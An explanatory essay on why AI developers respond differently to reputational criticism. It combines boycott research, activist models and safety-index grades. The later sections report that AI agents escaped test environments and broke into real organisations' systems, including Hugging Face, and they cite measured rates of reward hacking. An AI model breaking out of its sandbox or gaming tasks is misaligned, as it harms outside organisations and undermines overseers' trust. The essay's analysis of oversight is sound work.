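# Why some AI developers respond to reputational criticism and others do not

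## What counts as responding to criticism?

Reputational criticism is public criticism that has no legal force and works only by changing what other people think of a company and how they deal with it. Researchers, journalists, campaign groups and former employees publish complaints about safety at artificial intelligence companies, which are free to answer, argue or carry on. Scholars have studied why some firms in other industries give way to such criticism. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which independent experts grade companies on safety, gives one outside measure of each AI developer's safety record.

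Responsiveness is how quickly and how far a company changes its conduct after criticism, and how long the change lasts. Much of the argument about it concerns OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### The five companies

OpenAI sells ChatGPT and access to the models behind it. OpenAI's *About* gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (systems generally smarter than humans) benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's board and can replace directors at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owned 26% of the company in October 2025, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the rest.

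Anthropic sells its Claude models, mostly to customers who pay by use. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, but the seven co-founders kept 50.1% of the vote and a trust elects four of the seven directors. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* estimates that Amazon holds about 14.7% and Alphabet, Google's parent, about 13.7%.

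Google DeepMind is Alphabet's AI laboratory. It makes the Gemini models that Google builds into its search engine and cloud services, and it says it exists to build AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity. Alphabet also owns a stake in one of Google DeepMind's main rivals.

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and gets most of its revenue from advertising. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes, and its stated aim in AI is personal superintelligence for everyone.

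xAI, which Elon Musk founded to "understand the universe", makes the Grok chatbot. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it on 2 February 2026 and took to calling it SpaceXAI, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceXAI devient SpaceXSI* (2026). In October Musk announced another new name, SpaceXSI.

### From silence to a costly change

A company can respond to criticism in roughly six ways, listed below from the one that gives a critic the least to the one that gives the most.

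1. Silence: xAI comes closest, since the Future of Life Institute found no evidence there of a meaningful safety team or of any continuing engagement with the risk of AI catastrophe.
2. Attack on the critic: Meta has actively enforced a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars someone from speaking ill of the company, according to the same index.
3. Reassuring words: leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sound more careful in public than their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation would suggest, again in the index's judgement.
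4. Disclosure: OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and METR published a detailed account.
5. Written policy change: Google DeepMind extended its safety policy to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company.
6. Costly change in conduct: Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to that of its own employees and gave up its right to block what they publish.

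Attacking a critic ranks above silence only because it shows that someone inside the company noticed the criticism. People can disagree about whether a particular act is an attack. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all been posting about AI safety for weeks. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the company said they had mishandled sensitive information in breach of its policies. Balesni wrote that the three lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests. Korbak wrote that the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports both statements and OpenAI's denial that the firings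 had anything to do with speaking out. OpenAI gave few details, so outsiders have little evidence to decide between the two accounts. In September, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, which is awkward for both accounts.

Routine disclosure mostly takes the form of a system card (or model card), which a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and known risks. A card can embarrass a company but doesn't require it to change its conduct. A safety framework ought to do more, since it is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. All five companies have one. The Future of Life Institute found that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides, and that xAI has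 no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. A company may give up almost nothing by adding a paragraph to such a document, so a change in conduct should count as a separate step.

The example in the list concerns embedded evaluators, meaning outside safety assessors who work inside a developer with access close to that of its employees. Outside testers have usually seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out why that is too late: a model can do damage while the company is still using it internally, and much of the risk depends on the monitoring and procedures around it, which a tester of the finished model never sees. (Apollo is a testing organisation that hopes to do this work, so it has an interest, though others had made the same complaint before.)

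Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, the six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can ask them to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified. This counts as a concession, meaning a change that critics asked for and that requires the company to give something up. Anthropic gave up control over bad news about itself, but not to every evaluator. The biosafety group SecureBio, for instance, still needs permission to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, an existing business partner whose work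 Anthropic pays for. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that assessors should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and the work they would do, but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. On that account, OpenAI changed its conduct, but by less than it had promised.

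Companies can reverse the changes they make in response to criticism, so the size of a change is only part of the measure. A fair test is whether the change still holds a year later, and some fairly prominent commitments have failed it. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models neared a dangerous threshold, some of them by making the pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's nonprofit control has passed the test. In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that its board was reconsidering the corporate structure. In May 2025, after objections, it decided that the nonprofit would keep control, and the nonprofit still had control in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Nobody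 can apply the one-year test to embedded evaluators before the autumn of 2027.

### How criticism reaches the person who decides

Suppose a newspaper reports that a developer has released a model without a system card. For the story to change anything, it has to reach an audience that cares and whose opinion can hurt the company: staff, recruits, customers, investors, government buyers or regulators. That audience must have something to withhold and be willing to withhold it, and the person making the decision at the company has to feel the loss.

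Some audiences could withhold very large sums. Anthropic's five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Revenue for the period was $33.2 billion, so their share was more than $8 billion. These figures don't show whether any of the five would leave over a safety complaint.

Investors in the same company are in a weaker position, because they can sell their shares but cannot outvote the founders. Such arrangements insulate the person who decides from outside displeasure. Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) is that the founders and employees together can overrule even the trust that elects most of the board. An insulated company is not necessarily careless, but its behaviour depends more on what its founders want.

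Each of the usual explanations for why developers differ concerns one link in this chain. A public safety mission affects whether an audience hears and cares, since a company that has promised safety gives critics a promise to quote and has probably hired people who took it seriously. The suspicion that critics succeed only because they pick companies that listen is also about who hears them. Explanations based on employees, customers, investors or government buyers are about what each group can withhold. So is the idea that OpenAI has become less sensitive as it has grown, because a bigger company may miss any one recruit or customer less. Regulators can withhold things too, and can also compel companies to act. Founder control and the memory of past scandals affect whether the decision-maker feels the loss. A leader who has waited out one scandal may reasonably expect the next to pass too.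 Google DeepMind is harder to place, since its leaders answer to a much larger company with other concerns.

### The concession rule

The chain suggests that a company concedes when it expects to lose more by ignoring its critics than by conceding.

In a hypothetical case, a safety report costs $2 million to produce, and the company is trying to hire 40 recruits who are each worth $1 million to it. If criticism of the missing report puts off 10% of them, the company loses four recruits, worth $4 million, so it publishes. If criticism puts off 2%, the expected loss is $0.8 million, so it does not. The break-even point is 5%, where the loss equals the cost of the report. The company will not know the true percentage in advance, but if it thinks 10% and 2% are equally likely, its expected loss is $2.4 million, so it publishes.

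Insulating the decision-maker from the loss changes the decision, even though the recruits behave the same way. If that person feels only a quarter of the $4 million loss, they treat it as $1 million and the developer does not write the report.

So does the existence of cheaper responses. Say a reassuring blog post costs $0.1 million and wins back 60% of the recruits whom the criticism put off. The post then yields $2.4 million for $0.1 million, a net gain of $2.3 million. The report wins back all of them, $4 million for $2 million, a net gain of $2 million. The company writes the post. It was sensitive to criticism throughout, and its critics still got nothing but words. (This is one reason to be wary of treating "responds to criticism" as a yes-or-no property.)

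The rule's main omission is what leaders believe, since some of them agree with the critics. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes his view that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". A leader who thinks this might publish the safety report in the example even if criticism put off no recruits. Costs probably still matter to Amodei. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that the company will take in embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that Amodei also promised, on the day the shares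 began trading, that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". If that is true, outside criticism does not drive Anthropic's safety measures, and counting them as responses to critics overstates the critics' power.

Other leaders value defiance. In the invented example, a leader who would pay $3 million not to be seen giving in has a total cost of conceding of $5 million, so he refuses even when criticism drives away 10% of the recruits. If his admirers enjoy the fight, criticism may bring in supporters or customers, and more of it would make him less likely to concede.

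### Reputational and legal pressure

Legal pressure differs from reputational pressure in that a court, a regulator or a state attorney general can compel the company to act. In most of the cases that matter, companies faced both at the same time, so the distinction is clearer in principle than in practice.

It can be hard to tell whether a company is responding to criticism or to legal pressure, as with OpenAI's decision to leave its nonprofit in control. The company's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the decision came "after hearing from civic leaders" and after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Civic leaders could embarrass the company, while the attorneys general, who oversee charities, could have gone to court. Taylor gave both as reasons, and it would be a guess to say which one led to the decision. They may not be separate causes, since critics can try to persuade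 officials to use their legal powers against a company.

The same doubt applies to the written policies. The Future of Life Institute noted that all five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, so Google DeepMind may have made its additions as much to meet legal requirements as to answer critics. Critics also use the courts. Moran notes that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

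The order of events gives a little evidence about why developers committed to embedded evaluators. Amodei's proposal and Altman's pledge both came on 12 September 2026. On 29 September the leading developers signed an accord at the White House that committed them to outside auditors. The accord was voluntary, but a request from a president is a different kind of pressure from criticism in the press. A day later the press reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, was investigating AI companies' safety practices. In November OpenAI presented its agreements with assessors as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign of retreat from the pledge, and also observed that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. The pledges came before the accord and before any public news of the investigation,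 which favours a reputational explanation for them, but companies often learn of an inquiry before the public does. OpenAI's agreements with assessors came after both the accord and the news of the investigation, so their timing does not offer the same support for that explanation.

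## Which companies gave way to critics in other industries?

Campaigners have fought oil companies, banks, retailers and fast-food chains for decades, so researchers have enough cases to count. They have studied consumer boycotts the most. Brayden King, a management scholar at Northwestern University, explains in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott has little effect on sales. Shoppers tend to stick to their habits, and the protesters often weren't customers to begin with. But a boycott can damage a company's reputation, so research on boycotts is close to research on reputational criticism.

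### Press coverage and a falling reputation

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, asked why some boycotted corporations concede and others don't, using boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. He expected boycotts to threaten companies mainly through press coverage, and companies whose sales or reputation had recently fallen to be more likely to concede. Companies conceded more often when the boycott got a lot of press attention, and that attention had a larger effect when the company's reputation had already declined. In his summaries of these results in 2008 and 2011, King reported this larger effect only for declines in reputation, not in sales.

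In a later analysis by King of 133 boycotts against 177 firms, about 25% of the boycotts won a concession (Kellogg School, *Boycotts and the bottom line*, 2011). All 133 boycotts had been covered in a national newspaper, so the rate for boycotts in general is presumably lower.

Investors seem to respond to coverage too. King found that a target's share price fell by about 0.5% on average after a boycott was announced, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued. An earlier study that King led looked at 342 protests. According to BYU News, the target's shares fell by 0.1% for every paragraph that *The New York Times* printed about the protest, while the number of protesters made no difference. These are correlations. Editors may give more space to complaints with more merit, and companies might have conceded those anyway.

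Boycotts of firms near the top of *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired companies got 4.4 times the coverage of boycotts against unranked firms. In 2011 King advised companies with high reputations to concede early, and said others had less to lose by waiting. By 2017 he was less sure. He said so many companies were facing boycotts that a target might do better to "wait it out", but this was a guess based on how crowded the news was, not a result from his data.

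### How an activist chooses a target

Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, built a mathematical model of a campaign from the activist's side. The activist makes the company an offer with three parts: a demand, a reward for meeting it (public praise, say, or a promise to leave the company alone) and a harm for refusing. Write π for the company's profit, x₀ for its current practice, x₁ for the practice the activist demands, r for the reward and h for the harm. The company concedes if

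π(x₁) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h

This is the concession rule from the previous section with a reward added.

The activist can't be sure that the company will follow the rule, because some companies refuse on principle whatever it costs them. Let p be the probability that this one is responsive. If v is the value the activist puts on a practice, c(r) the cost of delivering the reward and g(h) the cost of delivering the harm, the activist's expected gain from the campaign is

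p[v(x₁) − v(x₀) − c(r)] − (1 − p)g(h)

The last term explains why activists target companies that will probably give in. The activist has to spend resources on harming a company only if it refuses, so threatening one that will probably concede takes few resources on average. The activist can therefore threaten greater harm and demand more, raising the demand until a responsive company is indifferent between conceding and refusing.

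Baron and Diermeier solve a simple version in which the activist's costs rise with the square of the reward or harm. Setting all its cost and value parameters to 1 gives the results below, in arbitrary units.

| Chance the company is responsive | Change demanded | Reward | Threatened harm | Activist's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

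The company that is four times as likely to be responsive faces a demand four times as large and a threat sixteen times as harsh, for the same reward. It is also worse off by the full amount of the threatened harm whether or not it concedes, because the activist has set the demand so that conceding is as bad for the company as refusing.

Most of the examples come from the Rainforest Action Network, an American environmental group. When it wanted to pressure a carmaker over climate change, it chose Ford, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford had one prominent brand to attack, while General Motors had many. Ford's chairman, Bill Ford, had a record of sympathy with environmental causes, and the company had just broken a promise to improve the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles by 25%. Other groups were already campaigning against it. Ford also had the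 worst average fuel economy of the American carmakers, so the group had a reason to choose it besides its being the company most likely to listen.

In the model, a company that expects an activist's demand has two defences. It can change its practices before anyone asks, and in the simple version a change less than half the size of the eventual demand is enough to deter the activist. But this works only if the activist can be trusted to stay away afterwards. Otherwise the early change becomes the starting point for the next demand. The company can also look tougher than it is by fighting lawsuits and shareholder resolutions that it might otherwise have settled. Baron and Diermeier point out that activism can therefore make a fairly reasonable company behave worse.

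Research on which companies activists target only partly fits the model. King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, found that companies that cultivated a responsible image were more likely to face a boycott. They suggest that such an image makes any lapse more noticeable, and that activists want the publicity a well-regarded target brings. However, McDonnell, Soule and King (2017), in *Taking Aim*, studied 300 large firms over fifteen years and argue that companies with the most resistant records also attract activists, while those in the middle attract the fewest. Activists may find a defiant company easier to campaign against, which the model does not account for.

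### Why the same campaign gets different answers

The blog post *The power of activism* (2009) summarises an exploratory study by Debora Spar and Lane La Mure, who sorted corporate responses to activists into pre-emption, capitulation and resistance. The Rainforest Action Network's campaign against banks that financed environmentally damaging projects drew at least the last two of these responses. Citigroup resisted for three years before giving in, JP Morgan Chase resisted for one, and Bank of America conceded immediately.

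The banks probably gave way partly because of the order in which the activists approached them. The first company to concede takes on a cost that its rivals don't have. After Citigroup gave in, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase to urge similar changes, and the activists accepted. The banks' past conduct may also have mattered. The columnist Alan Murray, whom Baron and Diermeier quote, thought three years of financial scandal had left the big banks without the courage or credibility to resist. His view fits King's finding about companies whose reputation has already dropped.

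Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton studied fourteen pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States to see why some cut pollution further than the law required. They attributed this partly to what they call a social licence, meaning the expectations of neighbours, environmental groups and the wider public, which a mill ignores at its own risk. What a mill could afford limited how far it would go. Managers' attitudes also differed, so mills under similar pressure did not all behave alike.

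Amer and Bonardi argue that activists may change an industry more through companies that act before they are attacked than through those that give in under attack. A count of boycotts that won concessions therefore leaves out some of the effect of criticism, because it doesn't include the companies that acted early.

### Good works in place of concessions

A company under attack can also change the subject. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) counted companies' press releases about charitable giving, environmental programmes, support for education and similar activities in the six months before a boycott and the six months after. They studied 221 cases from 1990 to 2005, pairing each boycotted firm with one of similar size and reputation that had made a similar number of such announcements but had not been boycotted.

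After the boycotts, the boycotted firms' average number of announcements rose from 2.42 to 3.37, while the comparison firms' average fell from 2.61 to about 2.4. Adjusting for each firm's other press releases, McDonnell and King estimate a rise of more than 50% relative to the comparison group. None of the press releases after a boycott mentioned it. The firms didn't give away more money per announcement either, so they were publishing more good news of the same kind.

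Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate of announcements of good works. A firm's past announcements mattered even more. An unranked firm that had made none before the boycott had less than a 1% chance of making four or more afterwards, but if it had made ten before, the chance was nearly 70%. For highly ranked firms, the chances were 8% and a little over 50%. McDonnell and King think that admired companies with a long record of good works feel protected by it and so respond less. They are inferring what executives believe from counts of press releases, and companies that already publish a great deal may just have less room to publish more.

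The study didn't measure concessions, so it doesn't show that good works replaced them in any given case. Companies can offer both. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) describes how Toyota, facing a boycott over an advertisement that critics called racist, withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend 35% more with minority businesses. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King over the television programmes it sponsored, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring support for "traditional American values on television".

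### Five predictions about AI developers

If AI developers behave like the companies in these studies, the following should be true of them.

1. Developers make costly changes mostly when criticism stays in the national press, and more readily when their reputation has already been falling. Quick concessions to complaints that few people noticed would count against this.
2. The usual answer to criticism is more good news about safety that doesn't address the complaint. Developers that already publish a lot of safety material should produce the most of it, with the possible exception of the most admired.
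3. Developers with a reputation for safety attract more criticism than their conduct explains, and so do openly defiant ones. (If so, critics' choice of soft targets will account for some of the apparent difference in responsiveness.)
4. A developer that concedes faces larger demands afterwards, and some developers act tougher than they are in order to avoid this. It would count against the prediction if critics moved on to other companies once they had won.
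5. A developer that concedes presses its rivals to do the same, and some rivals move before critics get to them. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators came on the day Amodei proposed them, which looks like this, but one case that was known beforehand is not a test.

The first and third predictions can conflict. An admired developer gets more media coverage, which should make it more likely to respond to critics, but its good reputation may also make it feel safe ignoring them.

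### Where the comparison is weak

Five developers are too few to repeat King's analysis of 177 firms. OpenAI differs from Meta in its mission, ownership, staff and history, so almost any explanation will fit the contrast between them. Comparing one company with itself before and after a change is probably more useful, although several things tend to change at the same time there too.

The boycott studies also cover only companies with publicly traded shares. For nearly all of its history, Anthropic had no daily share price that could fall after bad press. Meta and Alphabet have had one throughout, but those prices mostly reflect advertising, and a complaint about a model's safety tests could easily have no visible effect on them. The closest equivalents to a classic boycott, the 2020 advertiser boycott of Facebook and the 2023 advertiser withdrawal from X, concerned social networks, not AI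 models.

The timber company Boise Cascade lost customers when its critics targeted Home Depot and other retailers, and the Rainforest Action Network eventually forced it to stop logging old forests. AI developers may also be vulnerable through their staff, because they depend on a small number of researchers whom rivals would gladly hire. King notes in Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* that bad publicity can hurt a company's internal culture and recruitment. The boycott research treats this as a side effect, but it might be the main harm to an AI developer, in which case the older studies would understate how much criticism matters.

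The largest difference between these cases and AI is in the harms. When campaigners in the 1980s called Heinz a slaughterer of dolphins over its tuna fishing, dolphins were already dying, and the company could be asked to use different equipment. AI has caused real damage, including the attack on Hugging Face, but critics' gravest warnings are about catastrophes that haven't happened. Those warnings make weaker news stories, which puts critics of AI at a disadvantage if press coverage is what moves companies. Concessions are also hard to judge. Customers could find out whether Home Depot had stopped selling timber from old forests, but if a developer adopts a new safety procedure and no catastrophe follows, outsiders may never learn whether it worked.

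## How far apart are the AI developers in practice?

People who follow the industry often describe OpenAI and Anthropic as responsive to criticism, Meta and xAI as unresponsive, and Google DeepMind as somewhere in between. Anecdotes supporting this are easy to find because critics rarely ask every company for the same thing at the same time. A few cases allow a more direct comparison. Outside graders have scored the companies on the same criteria. Four of the companies had very similar accidents in 2026 and had to decide what to tell the public. In September 2026, Amodei put one proposal to the whole industry.

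### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mostly from company documents and news reports, and emailed each company a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release, or whether it publishes its whistleblowing policy. Seven outside reviewers, most of them academics, then graded the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of extremely powerful AI), governance, and information sharing. The reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and not all of them graded every area.

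The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. It averages the reviewers' grades within each area, then averages the six areas. The table shows each developer's score in every edition and whether it answered the survey.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13, no | 2.64, no | 2.67, yes | 2.66, yes |
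| OpenAI | 1.32, no | 2.10, yes | 2.31, yes | 2.28, yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55, no | 1.76, no | 2.08, yes | 2.01, yes |
| Meta | 0.65, no | 1.06, no | 1.10, no | 1.32, yes |
| xAI | 0.75, yes | 1.23, yes | 1.17, yes | 0.65, no |

OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the last two editions, but its score fell by only 0.03, from just above the 2.3 needed for a C+ to just below it. (The text of the July report still gives OpenAI a C+ in one place.) Such small changes probably mean nothing. Two of the eight reviewers left between the editions and one joined, and the institute added two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use.

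The changes in Meta's and xAI's index scores are large enough to take seriously. In December 2025, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth, but only 0.07 points separated them, which gave some support for grouping them together. By July 2026, Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh, 0.67 points behind Meta. About 70% of the change in the gap came from xAI's decline and the rest from Meta's improvement. xAI is now about as far below Meta as Meta is below Google DeepMind.

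xAI's grade for governance went from D to F and its grade for information sharing from C to D. It already had an F for current harms, partly because of reports that Grok had produced sexualised images of minors, and another F for existential safety. Meta's grades rose for risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. They fell for current harms, where a reviewer cited Meta's record on children's safety and a $375 million jury finding. So Meta improved mainly in its testing, policies and disclosure, and did worse in the area that covers harm to actual people.

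The highest overall grade in any edition is a C+. Meta scored 1.32 in July 2026, the same as OpenAI had scored only 19 months earlier, in December 2024. The institute has changed its indicators since then, so the matching scores don't prove that Meta is 19 months behind.

### Who answered the survey

Answering a watchdog's questions is a way of responding to criticism, though it takes little effort. The companies' records of answering are almost the reverse of what their reputations would suggest.

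The Future of Life Institute sent six companies 85 questions for the first edition of its index, the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, answered them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project. Companies that didn't engage lost one grade step in the transparency area. xAI and Zhipu AI both got a C there, the best grade of the six, while Anthropic got a D+.

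In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute sent a shorter survey. OpenAI answered this time and xAI answered again, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. Anthropic and Google DeepMind first took part in December 2025, leaving Meta as the only one of the five that had not. In 2026 Meta answered for the first time, but xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, did not.

Companies that answer the survey aren't necessarily more careful. xAI answered the first survey but got an F for risk assessment in that edition, and Anthropic had the highest score both times it didn't answer. A company that has published little may gain more from answering than one that can point to a lot of published material. Similarly, McDonnell and King found that admired firms with a long record of good works reacted less when boycotted.

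Participation in the survey rose in late 2025, and there are at least two possible explanations. One is that not answering became embarrassing once most rivals had answered. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that participation "shows that they care". He publishes the index, so he has a reason to want this to be true. The other is that companies were by then preparing much of the same information for American and European regulators, which made the survey less work.

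xAI's silence in 2026 is harder to read. The survey went out on 20 April, eleven weeks after SpaceX bought the company. The new owner may have cared less about the index, or the people who used to answer it may have left, but either would be a guess.

### Whether the grader is neutral

The Future of Life Institute isn't a disinterested observer. It states that its index is meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", so the index is itself an example of the pressure this comparison is trying to measure. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for the December edition, quotes Tegmark complaining that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants". In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Axios pointed out that several of the reviewers are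 prominent researchers and advocates who share the institute's worries about advanced AI. It also quoted Mistral, the French developer that came last, objecting that the method penalises open models.

This bias probably matters more for the absolute grades than for the order of the companies. A reviewer who thinks nobody has a credible plan for controlling superintelligence will mark everyone down. Many indicators are also facts a reader can check, such as whether a policy exists. But some favor companies that agree with the institute. One is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely, which the institute lists among its own projects. This does little to separate the five companies, because none of their leaders has signed. Another indicator covers positions on AI safety laws,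 and Anthropic has gained credit for being more supportive of legislation than its American rivals.

A more serious weakness is that the Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies tell it and assumes that their official reports are true. It also admits that it has trouble telling a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little. This second problem matters less in a study of responses to criticism, because disclosure is one of the responses.

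### Promises to the White House

A larger group of companies made the same eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, on the safety and security of AI and on public trust in it. Seven companies signed in July 2023, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what these sixteen companies, which do not include xAI, had done to meet the commitments.

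The research team broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to look for flaws and whether it reports what its models can't do. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

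OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic scored 80.0%, Google 76.7% and Meta 66.7%. The average signatory scored 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Meta was only five indicators behind OpenAI and well above average.

The order of the leading companies depends on what the grader counts. The first AI Safety Index ranked Anthropic first, Google DeepMind second and OpenAI third, using evidence up to 27 November 2024, about five weeks before the cut-off for the White House study. Meta came last of the four in both assessments.

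In the White House study, a company earned a point by publishing evidence of some step in the right direction, and Wang and colleagues gave credit even where the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Google got the point for giving its trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority, but OpenAI, which had the highest total score, did not. Meta and ten other companies scored nothing for protecting their model weights (the files that contain a trained model). Some of them may protect their weights well without disclosing how, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting.

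Companies that signed early scored higher, with the July 2023 group averaging 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, and suggest that the early signatories' business practices already suited the commitments. Six of the seven early signatories were also members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the safety of advanced AI. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the later group's average, so signing early seems to have made little difference by itself.

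This limits how well the scores measure responsiveness. A company that already tested its models and published the results could have signed in July 2023 and scored well 17 months later without changing anything. Knowing whether the promise had any effect would require each company's score from before it signed.

Both scorecards rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tests the models directly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports its results from December 2026, including rates of reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and two Anthropic models had rates of 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But other Google models were the best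 at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads, with Anthropic's close behind. The reward-hacking figures fit the usual contrast, but with Google scoring badly alongside xAI. However, they reflect how companies train their models, and a company could train a well-behaved model while ignoring its critics.

### Break-ins during safety tests

Developers test whether their models can break into computer systems, normally inside a sealed environment with invented targets. Several times in 2026, models being tested reached the internet and entered the systems of real organisations.

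| Company | When it happened | When the public learned | Who disclosed it first | What the company blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 16 July for the attack, later that month for OpenAI's part | Hugging Face, the victim | Its own agents |
| Anthropic | From April | 30 July | Anthropic | Misconfigured tests |
| Meta | Not reported | August | Meta | An error in a testing firm's environment |
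| Google | May | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* | The testing firm's set-up; it said its model acted appropriately |

OpenAI had the least choice about disclosure, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It published the report in August, on the same day METR published its investigation.

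Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs for incidents and found three, according to The Insider's *Gemini во время тестов взломал три компании*, a Russian-language comparison of the incidents. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, dates the announcement to 30 July, less than three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, which probably prompted the review. Meta reported a case in August. The Insider does not say whether a journalist had asked Meta about it first.

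Google took the longest to disclose. Irregular, the Israeli testing firm, told Google at the end of July that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Google did not make this public for about seven weeks, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Anthropic and Meta both made their own disclosures in that time. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google had been one of the only AI laboratories yet to disclose a security lapse.

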